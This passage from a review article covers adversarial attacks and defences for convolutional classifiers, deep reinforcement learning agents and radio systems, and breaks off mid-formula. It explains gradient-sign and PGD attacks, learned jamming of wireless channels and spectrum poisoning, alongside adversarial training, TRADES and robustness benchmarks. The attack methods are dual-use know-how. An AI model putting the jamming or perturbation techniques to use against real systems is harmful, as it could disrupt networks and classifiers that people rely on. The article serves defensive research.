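# Defences against adversarial attacks on convolutional networks and deep reinforcement learning, and how they relate to defences against wireless jamming

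## What is attacked and what the attacker can do

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a change to something the system receives or learns from, chosen to make it give a wrong answer or take a bad action. Spammers mounted early versions in the 2000s, adding innocent words to their mail until learned filters let it through. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when researchers showed that image-recognition networks fail on altered pictures that look unchanged to a person. The problem now extends to radios, which can use learned models to identify signals and pick channels. A jammer, a device that transmits to block someone else's transmission, can use a learned model too.

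### The systems under attack

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small learned filters along its input, usually an image, and turns their responses into a score for each possible class. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, applied this design to radio. Their network identified which of 11 modulations a signal used, a modulation being the way a sender encodes data on a carrier wave. Each input held 128 consecutive samples with two numbers per sample, like an image two pixels wide. The network reached about 87.4 per cent accuracy on simulated test signals.

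A reinforcement learning agent does not classify; it acts, and learns from the results. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard model of its situation, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The odds of each new state depend only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. Learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

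return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. In *deep* reinforcement learning a neural network does the estimating. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. An actor-critic agent has two networks instead. The actor gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates V, the return to expect from the current situation. After each step, training computes the temporal-difference error,

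δ = r + γV(next) − V(current),

which is positive when the step turned out better than the critic's estimate. A positive error makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Dynamic channel access is a decision problem of this kind. In each time slot, a transmitter chooses a radio channel while channel conditions change. *A Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Multichannel Access* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses an actor-critic agent to make this choice, with a reward of +1 for a good channel and −1 for a bad one. The agent observes the condition of only the channel it picked, so the problem is a partially observable MDP, and the agent has to infer the pattern of channel conditions from its past choices and their results.

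Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) used this agent as the victim in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulation, two of 16 channels are good at any moment, and in each slot there is a 0.95 probability that the good pair changes to the next in a fixed rotation. Channel-access accuracy is the share of slots in which the agent picks a channel that is good and free of jamming. With no jammer present, the trained agent's accuracy was around 95 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for picking at random.

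### How a small change does large damage

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 brought accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51 per cent correctly classified, so the size of a change does not by itself explain the damage.

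Small changes to a model's inputs can change its answer if the attacker chooses their directions well. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products to get a score, and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.01 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0. A score of 0.8 becomes −0.2, and the answer changes to "no". If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.03.

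Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalise this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the score can move by ε × m × n. The possible change in the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each input stays the same. With 100,000 inputs, roughly the number in a small colour photograph, and weights of the same size, the score in the example would move by 100.

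Deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it around any given input, because designers favour components that are easy to train, and those components behave almost linearly. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, follows from the argument. The attacker computes how the model's loss (its measure of error) changes with each input, then moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

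change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

One such step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the classification produced by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a network stronger than a linear one misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The success of such a crude method is decent evidence for the linear account, though it does not rule out other causes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a later and stronger attack, takes many small steps instead of a single large one.

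### Budgets and knowledge

An attack is only meaningful if the change to the input is limited, since anyone can change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" by replacing the photograph. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the size of the change. An l-infinity budget caps the change to any single input, as in the example above. An l2 budget caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change many inputs slightly or a few inputs by more. Moving all 1,000 inputs by 0.01 uses an l2 budget of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32.

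For images, the l-infinity norm roughly measures how noticeable a perturbation is to a viewer. For radio, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, argue that l2 is the natural choice because it accounts for the power of the attacker's signal. They consider a perturbation nearly imperceptible if its power is no greater than that of the noise already at the receiver.

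What the attacker knows about the model matters as much as the size of the perturbation. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access, but can often succeed anyway because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input built against one model often defeats another. When Szegedy and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers, examples built against one small network caused 20.3 per cent errors in a second network with smaller hidden layers, whereas random noise of greater average size caused none. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker, at 6.6 per cent. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model and use examples built against it to attack the target, though the success rate varies considerably between pairs of models.

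Deep reinforcement learning agents are also vulnerable to these attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) treated the agent's preferred action as the "correct class" and applied the fast gradient sign method to the screen images of four Atari games. In many cases, perturbations with an l-infinity limit of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more, although changes that small would be lost in conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. Attacks built on a separately trained policy did less harm, and those built on a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less, but even these lowered scores significantly in most games.

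### Three points of attack

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on a learning agent: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Three broader categories are more useful for comparing attacks on images, agents and radios. The attacker can alter the input, act in the environment, or corrupt the training data.

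An attacker who alters the input changes only what the model receives, not the world itself. Adversarial images are attacks of this kind, as is the observation attack of Huang and colleagues. Crafted radio signals are the wireless counterpart. Sadeghi and Larsson added small designed signals to the input of a convolutional modulation classifier, and could cause 100 per cent misclassification when the added power matched the noise level. Because this attack requires the attacker to know the exact incoming signal and transmit in step with it, which is difficult, they also built a single "universal" perturbation for use on any signal. At one tenth of the signal's power, it cut accuracy by half, far more than random noise of equal power did. A version built on a substitute network and shifted randomly in time was almost as damaging. However, their model adds the perturbation directly at the receiver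 and omits the distortion that transmission through the air would cause.

An attacker who acts in the environment leaves the victim's observations accurate but makes the victim's situation worse. In a game, the attacker can use an adversarial policy, which is the behaviour of an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail. In radio, the equivalent is ordinary jamming of the data phase, the part of a time slot in which the transmitter sends its message. The message is lost even though the transmitter read the channel correctly.

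Poisoning, or corrupting the training data, does its harm later, when the victim acts on what it has learned. If an agent keeps learning while under attack, the same attack can do harm both immediately and later. For example, a jammer that blocks a good channel stops the current transmission and also makes the agent train on a reward of −1 for a sound choice.

Jamming the sensing phase can count as different kinds of attack, depending on how the transmitter uses its measurements. A transmitter that shares a channel listens briefly at the start of each slot and sends only if the channel seems idle. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) simulates an adversary that transmits during this listening period. If the transmitter is using the measurement to decide whether to send, the attack alters its input, and the transmitter stays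 silent on a free channel. Throughput fell from 98.96 per cent of the ideal to 3.13 per cent, whereas using the same energy to jam the much longer data phase reduced it only to 41.67 per cent. If the transmitter is collecting measurements for retraining, the same transmission is a poisoning attack. Throughput then fell to 87.27 per cent with no further attack, and a monitor watching the data phase would have found no jamming signal.

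### Conventional anti-jamming and the jammer that learns

*Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (Pirayesh and Zeng, 2021) describes a ten-dollar USB device that anyone can program to jam 20 MHz of bandwidth at up to 100 milliwatts, which is also the power limit of most Wi-Fi equipment. The conventional defences are older than machine learning. One is power control, in which the transmitter raises its power until the receiver can decode the signal despite noise and interference. This fails when the transmitter reaches its hardware limit and the jammer can still increase its power.

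Spread-spectrum methods rely on a secret shared by transmitter and receiver. In frequency hopping, they jump between channels in a pseudo-random order that the jammer doesn't know. In code spreading, they use a secret sequence to spread the signal itself. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that frequency hopping has a finite range of frequencies, so a jammer can block many at once, and that code spreading requires complex design and more energy than a small sensor can easily spare.

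A jammer can undermine a transmitter's secrecy by learning to predict when it will send. *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) simulates a jammer that listens to a single shared channel and notes when the receiver sends an acknowledgement, the short signal that confirms a delivery. The jammer trains a network to predict the next successful transmission and jams only when it predicts one. This reduced throughput from 0.766 packets per slot to 0.050, compared with 0.383 for random jamming and 0.140 for a jammer that reacted to the current signal level.

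Wang and colleagues built the multichannel version, in which the jammer is an actor-critic agent. It observes one channel per slot and receives its highest reward when it chooses the same good channel as the victim. They chose this design because a jammer usually can't access the victim's observations and so can't craft an adversarial input. Against a victim that picked a random channel a tenth of the time, the jammer cut average channel-access accuracy from above 85 per cent to about 14 per cent. Even when they limited the jammer to 30 per cent of slots, accuracy was only 34.6 per cent.

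None of this shows that a neural network can predict a well-made secret hopping sequence. But a transmitter looking for good channels cannot follow such a sequence blindly, because if two channels in 16 are good, blind hopping succeeds only one time in eight. To do better, the transmitter must follow the pattern of good channels, and a patient jammer can learn to follow the transmitter. Channel choice also has limits. Pirayesh and Zeng hold that only the physical layer, the part of a radio that sends and decodes the signal, can thwart jamming, because no rule for sharing channels helps a receiver that cannot decode. They are surely right about a jammer strong enough to cover every channel, but the jammer of Wang and colleagues covers one channel at a time, so the victim can move to another.

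In their introduction, Wang and colleagues group defences for convolutional networks, for reinforcement learning agents and against jamming as one growing body of work. Researchers in this area have taken four approaches. The first is adversarial training, which means training the model on the worst inputs or situations they can construct. The second is to check an input for signs of tampering, or clean it, before the model uses it. The third is to prove a certificate, a guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the output or pushes the reward below a stated level. The fourth, which Wang and colleagues use in their own three defences, is to keep the attacker from learning what the defender will do.

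## Training image classifiers on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training trains a classifier on the most damaging inputs an attacker can build within the budget. If the classifier labels those correctly, it also labels the less damaging ones correctly, so the defender doesn't need to guess which attack will be used. The difficulty is finding the most damaging input, or something close to it, for every training image while the network changes with every update.

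### A single step

Goodfellow and colleagues made this affordable with the fast gradient sign method. At each update they built an adversarial copy of every image, using the network as it stood at that moment, and gave the clean and altered copies equal weight:

training loss = ½ × loss(x) + ½ × loss(x + ε × sign(gradient))

On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the error rate on images attacked in this way fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent in an early run. The network's confidence in its wrong answers was still high, averaging 81.4 per cent.

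An attacker can lower the score of the 1,000-input linear model described earlier by at most 1.0. To get a "yes" example right in the worst case, training must therefore either push its score above 1.0, rather than just above zero as in ordinary training, or shrink the weights so that the attacker can lower the score by less. Training on random noise requires neither change, because the noise's effects on the score mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by training two networks on noisy digits, with the noise limited to the same ε. These networks misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent of adversarial digits, about as many as a network with no special training.

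A single step finds the worst input only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line all the way to the edge of the budget, which it often does when ε is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that when ε was large, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images the single-step method produces and had no resistance to PGD.

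### Many steps

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, no change in S would fool the network on those images.

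Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each training image, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value.
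5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network on the altered image with its correct label.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel was originally 120, so it may range from 112 to 128, and the attack has brought it to 127. If the gradient there is +0.03, the pixel moves up by 2 to 129, because only the gradient's sign counts. That is outside the budget, so the attack sets it back to 128. A second pixel, originally 60, is at 55 and has a gradient of −0.4. It moves down by 2 to 53, which is within its range of 52 to 68.

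Step 5 treats the altered image as an ordinary training example, although the worst alteration changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

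Mądry and colleagues also made the bolder claim that a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack that uses gradients. To test this, they took individual images and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find anything much worse. This evidence comes from many searches with one method, so a rare, much worse input could still exist. Proving that none does requires certified training, which a later section describes.

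The CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack. Black-box attacks did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2 per cent on examples built with PGD on an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0 per cent on those built on a copy with ordinary training. Network size mattered a great deal, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn to classify clean images. Mądry and colleagues explain this by the shape of the boundary between classes, which must go around a small box of permitted changes about each image, not just the image itself.

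### Cheaper training and its sudden collapse

A ten-step attack makes each training update take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so researchers returned to single-step attacks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and Rice (2020) showed that single-step training works about as well as PGD training if the attack starts from a random point within the budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes that reached 45 per cent accuracy under PGD, while an earlier method for speeding up adversarial training had needed ten hours.

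They also named a weakness of the method, catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its resistance to multi-step attacks partway through training but still resists the single-step attack it trains on. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network with the plain single-step method and saved it every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line between a robust version of the network and a collapsed one. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its level, but robust accuracy dropped by 69 to 77 per cent of its value. Because the loss barely changed, minimising it did almost nothing to push the network back towards robustness.

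The robust version in that comparison was a running average of the network's recent parameters, which many training recipes already include. Pan's method checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after each pass through the data and resets the network to this average when accuracy drops too far. Combined with extra loss terms that keep clean and adversarial outputs close together, this removed the collapse in every run. The reset does not fix plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. With a small network, Pan's method reached 50.45 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it did slightly better than a multi-step reference with about half the computation.

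### Separating two kinds of error

PGD training uses the attacked image alone, so it gives the designer no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the clean image wrong, in which case the attacker need do nothing, or it gets the clean image right but some permitted change crosses the boundary into another class. No image falls under both descriptions, so the two rates add up:

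robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the error rate on clean images. The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that a perturbation within the budget can move across its decision boundary. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, natural error was 12.7 per cent and error under 20-step PGD was 54.2 per cent, which leaves a boundary error of at least 41.5 per cent. Most of the failures under attack were therefore on images the network classified correctly without an attack.

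Zhang and colleagues' toy example shows that lowering either natural or robust error can raise the other. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, the range is divided into strips of width ε, and the correct class alternates from strip to strip. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips. A classifier that learns the pattern perfectly has a natural error of zero, but every point is within 0.1 of a neighbouring strip, so the attacker can always change the answer, and robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, and an attack cannot change its answers, so its natural and robust errors are both 50 per cent.

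The example depends on the awkward assumption that the true class changes within the attacker's budget. With only two strips, each 0.5 wide, and the same budget of 0.1, the perfect classifier would be fragile only near the line between them. The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but it doesn't establish how much of the trade-off in photographs has the same cause.

The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

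training loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output on the clean image and x′ is any image within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and attacked images, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. PGD finds x′ as before, except that it starts a tiny random shift away from x, because at x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The second term never uses the label y, so training can also use unlabelled images.

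The weight 1/λ sets the exchange rate. For a small network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robustness by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 47.04 per cent for the earlier method under the same attack.

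### Progress on CIFAR-10

Scores that authors measure with their own attacks are hard to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests all entries with AutoAttack and records a lower figure when anyone finds a stronger attack on a particular model. In April 2026 its standings for CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, included these:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
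|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Single step with random start (2020) | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| TRADES (2019; budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES with 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| TRADES with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The older entries support the claim that PGD covers other attacks. AutoAttack came years after the PGD-trained network, yet it lowered the network's accuracy only from 45.8 per cent in the original tests to 44.04 per cent. TRADES lost about three and a half points. By contrast, the accuracy of several defences from the same period fell to almost zero when researchers designed attacks for them.

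The last row of the table is the work of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and large networks trained adversarially soon exhaust them, so recent methods add images from a generative model. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how much robustness more of everything would buy. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a family of convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the results to a formula of this form:

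loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. The formula predicted the results of training on two sets of synthetic images that were not used to fit it.

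It also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing, which grows with N × D, between N and D. With high-quality images, the optimal N grows roughly as computing to the power 0.48, and the optimal D to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more computing, the network should be about nine times larger and trained on about eleven times more images. By this standard, the 2023 leader was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images, and gained about a point of robust accuracy. They set their record with a larger network and more computing.

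Their fitted curve, however, levels off near 90 per cent robust accuracy, even with unlimited and perfect synthetic images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than their best model used. They estimated that this would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

To find out why accuracy would have a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model had misclassified. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the image no longer clearly showed its labelled class. Some were blurred, and others looked convincingly like something else. Assuming that people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71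 to 79.49 per cent.

The awkward assumption in the toy example therefore holds for a minority of real photographs, whose true class can change within a budget of 8/255. When it does, the benchmark's "correct" answer is wrong, and no training method should be expected to give it. But the human figure is based on three people from the research team, and the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any network the team trained. Even if both figures are right, the best model is still about 17 points below human performance.

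The curve also applies only to WideResNets. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used TRADES and 50 million synthetic images to train a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The model reached 74.97 per cent robust and 95.76 per cent clean accuracy, both higher than the RobustBench leader's, though it was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. The leaderboard's first place had not changed by June, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

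Much of the transformer's gain came from longer training. The same network scored 72.17 per cent after 2,000 passes through the data and 74.97 per cent after 10,000. Wu and colleagues also varied the mix of real and synthetic images for a smaller transformer. Its accuracy under PGD was 56.85 per cent with real images alone and 73.77 per cent when 90 per cent of the images were synthetic. For this kind of network at least, the shortage of data had been the larger obstacle.

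### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust model, but seldom what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the missing comparison for 186 robust models from four RobustBench tracks. The last column below gives the average loss of clean accuracy against an ordinary model with the same or a closely related architecture:

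| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The l2 budget for CIFAR-10 allows only a weaker attack, so the two CIFAR-10 rows are not a fair comparison of the norms.

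About half of the comparisons use a related architecture, because nobody had published a result for the exact one with ordinary training. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 figure falls to 13.96 points, while the CIFAR-10 figures rise slightly. The averages also include many older models, and one that lost more than half its clean accuracy in exchange for a provable guarantee. Recent leaders lose far less accuracy. Bunzel's stand-in for the 2023 leader's architecture scores 95.34 per cent with ordinary training, about two points above the robust model. That gap probably understates the loss, since the stand-in is a smaller network and was trained without 50 million extra images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary classifier of any design, which scores 99.50 per cent, by 5.85 points on average.

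Whether robustness justifies the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary classifier is 7.59 points more accurate on clean images than an average CIFAR-10 model from the l-infinity track, but always wrong under attack. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about one input in eight is adversarial. For the 73.71 per cent model against the best ordinary classifier, the break-even point is about one in fourteen. Few photo collections face that many attacks. However, average accuracy over all inputs is the wrong measure for systems whose attackers choose when to strike, or where a single successful attack does serious harm.

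Some designers reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. Two RobustBench entries that mix the outputs of two such networks have about 95.2 per cent clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 69.71 and 68.06 per cent. Their clean accuracy is a point and a half higher than the leader's, but their robust accuracy is 4 to 6 points lower.

### Changes outside the budget

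All these scores are for attackers who stay within the budget used in training. Real attackers have no reason to do so, and could make larger changes, make changes that are small under a different norm, or warp the image in a way that no norm describes well.

Mądry and colleagues tried the first two. Their networks were at least as accurate against smaller changes as against those they had trained on, as the worst-case argument predicts, but accuracy on digits dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger than the training limit. The digit network also seemed to resist l2 attacks, which it had never trained on.

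Later work was less encouraging. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types (2019)* reports that networks trained against elastic deformation, which warps an image as if it were printed on rubber, gained little against other kinds of change and sometimes became more vulnerable to them. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a set of new attacks on ImageNet classifiers and found that existing defences offered little protection. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness (2020)* reports that adversarial training made classifiers worse at handling distortions that no attacker designed, such as waves and blocked-out regions. In the same experiments, training on some of those distortions improved resistance to most of the other changes tested, including adversarial ones.

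Proponents of the min-max approach can answer that the formula works for any set S. Mądry and colleagues chose the l-infinity budget as a starting point and themselves called for better measures of similarity. On this view, the failures come from the choice of S and can be fixed by adding more kinds of change to it. The reply is fair, but it concedes some of the method's original appeal, because a defender who no longer has to guess the attacker's algorithm must still guess what kind of change the attacker will make.

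Adding more kinds of change to S also involves trade-offs. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, increasing resistance to one kind of change must reduce resistance to another. They found similar trade-offs in practice. A digit classifier trained on l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together (an l1 budget caps the sum of all the changes) reached only 50 per cent robust accuracy, and networks trained on several attacks did worse against each than networks trained on that attack alone. This was partly due to gradient masking, in which training makes gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Gradient masking may also have made the earlier l2 result on digits look better than it was.

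Another approach keeps S the same and changes the training objective. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks (2022)* derives a bound on how much robustness a classifier can lose under attacks from outside S. The bound is tighter if the network's outputs vary little across all the permitted versions of an image. Adding a penalty for that variation to adversarial training improved accuracy against unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet. However, the bound covers only particular kinds of unforeseen attack, so a defender who relies on it must still make some assumption about how far the attacker's changes can differ from those used in training.

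## Training agents on worst-case observations

Adversarial training works for classifiers partly because every altered image still has a known correct label, and a mistake on one image does not affect the next. An agent has neither advantage. It learns only from rewards, which may arrive long after the action that earned them, and its training data change whenever its policy does. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that such difficulties explain why researchers have built few defences for agents.

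Mistakes also accumulate. A classifier's error on one image doesn't affect the others, but an agent with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal move at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps. The attacker can also choose when to strike. In the video game Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle goes while the ball is travelling away, but a wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. In 2017, Lin and colleagues designed an attack that altered the agent's observations at only some time steps.

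### First attacks and first defences

Huang and colleagues trained their Atari agents with DQN and with two policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable. For a given ε, attacks with an l1 budget, which lets the attacker change a few pixels by a lot, did the most harm. In Pong, the most effective such change added a false ball below the real one.

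These attacks treat the agent's preferred action as the correct label, which is reasonable if the agent already plays well. But early in training the preferred action is often bad, so a defence that makes the same assumption could teach the agent to repeat its mistakes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020; not the team behind TRADES) found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that attacking an agent during training, the obvious defence, often made things worse. A Pong agent trained with half its frames under attack scored 10.1 on clean frames, where an ordinary agent scored the maximum of 21. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, the Pong agent trained under attack scored −21, the minimum. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper scored 3,168 with ordinary training, 174 when attacked in half the training steps, and 6 when attacked in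 all of them. An agent that sees false observations from the start probably seldom acts well enough to learn good behaviour.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues set out the problem formally as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary MDP, a set B(s) of the observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. Each step runs as follows:

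1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ŝ from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent chooses an action a using its policy for ŝ.
4. The environment moves to a new state s′ and pays a reward, both of which depend on a and the true state s.

For example, a car with a false GPS reading steers according to the reported position, but its actual position is unchanged, so it hits a wall.

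For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of a state satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where p gives the odds of each new state and R the reward. The false observation ŝ appears only in the policy; the transition and reward use the true s. The minimum also takes account of later attacks, because V(s′) is itself a worst-case value. Starting from any guess for V and applying the equation repeatedly leads to the right answer, at least when there are few enough states to list.

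Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three states and two actions, a reward of 1 for each correct choice, and γ = 0.99. The best ordinary policy is always right and has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. But the correct action differs between states, and the agent sees whichever of the three states the adversary chooses to show it, so the adversary can make every choice wrong and cut the value to 0. A policy that ignores its observation and picks at random is right half the time, so its value is 50 with or without the adversary.

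In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but the example shows that this fails under attack. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no best policy among those that depend only on the current observation, because raising the worst-case value of one state can lower that of another.

They could still bound the damage. For any policy,

largest loss of value ≤ α × largest D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × (largest reward)

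D is the total variation distance, the most that the probability of any set of actions can change when the agent sees ŝ instead of s. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is 19,802. Since the agent in the example can lose at most 100, the bound is informative only if D stays below about 0.005. The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee, but it gives training a clear target, which is to keep the policy from changing when the observation changes.

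### Keeping the action steady

Zhang and colleagues turned this target into a penalty, or regulariser, that they added to the ordinary training loss. For a DQN agent, the penalty is

Σₛ max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c }

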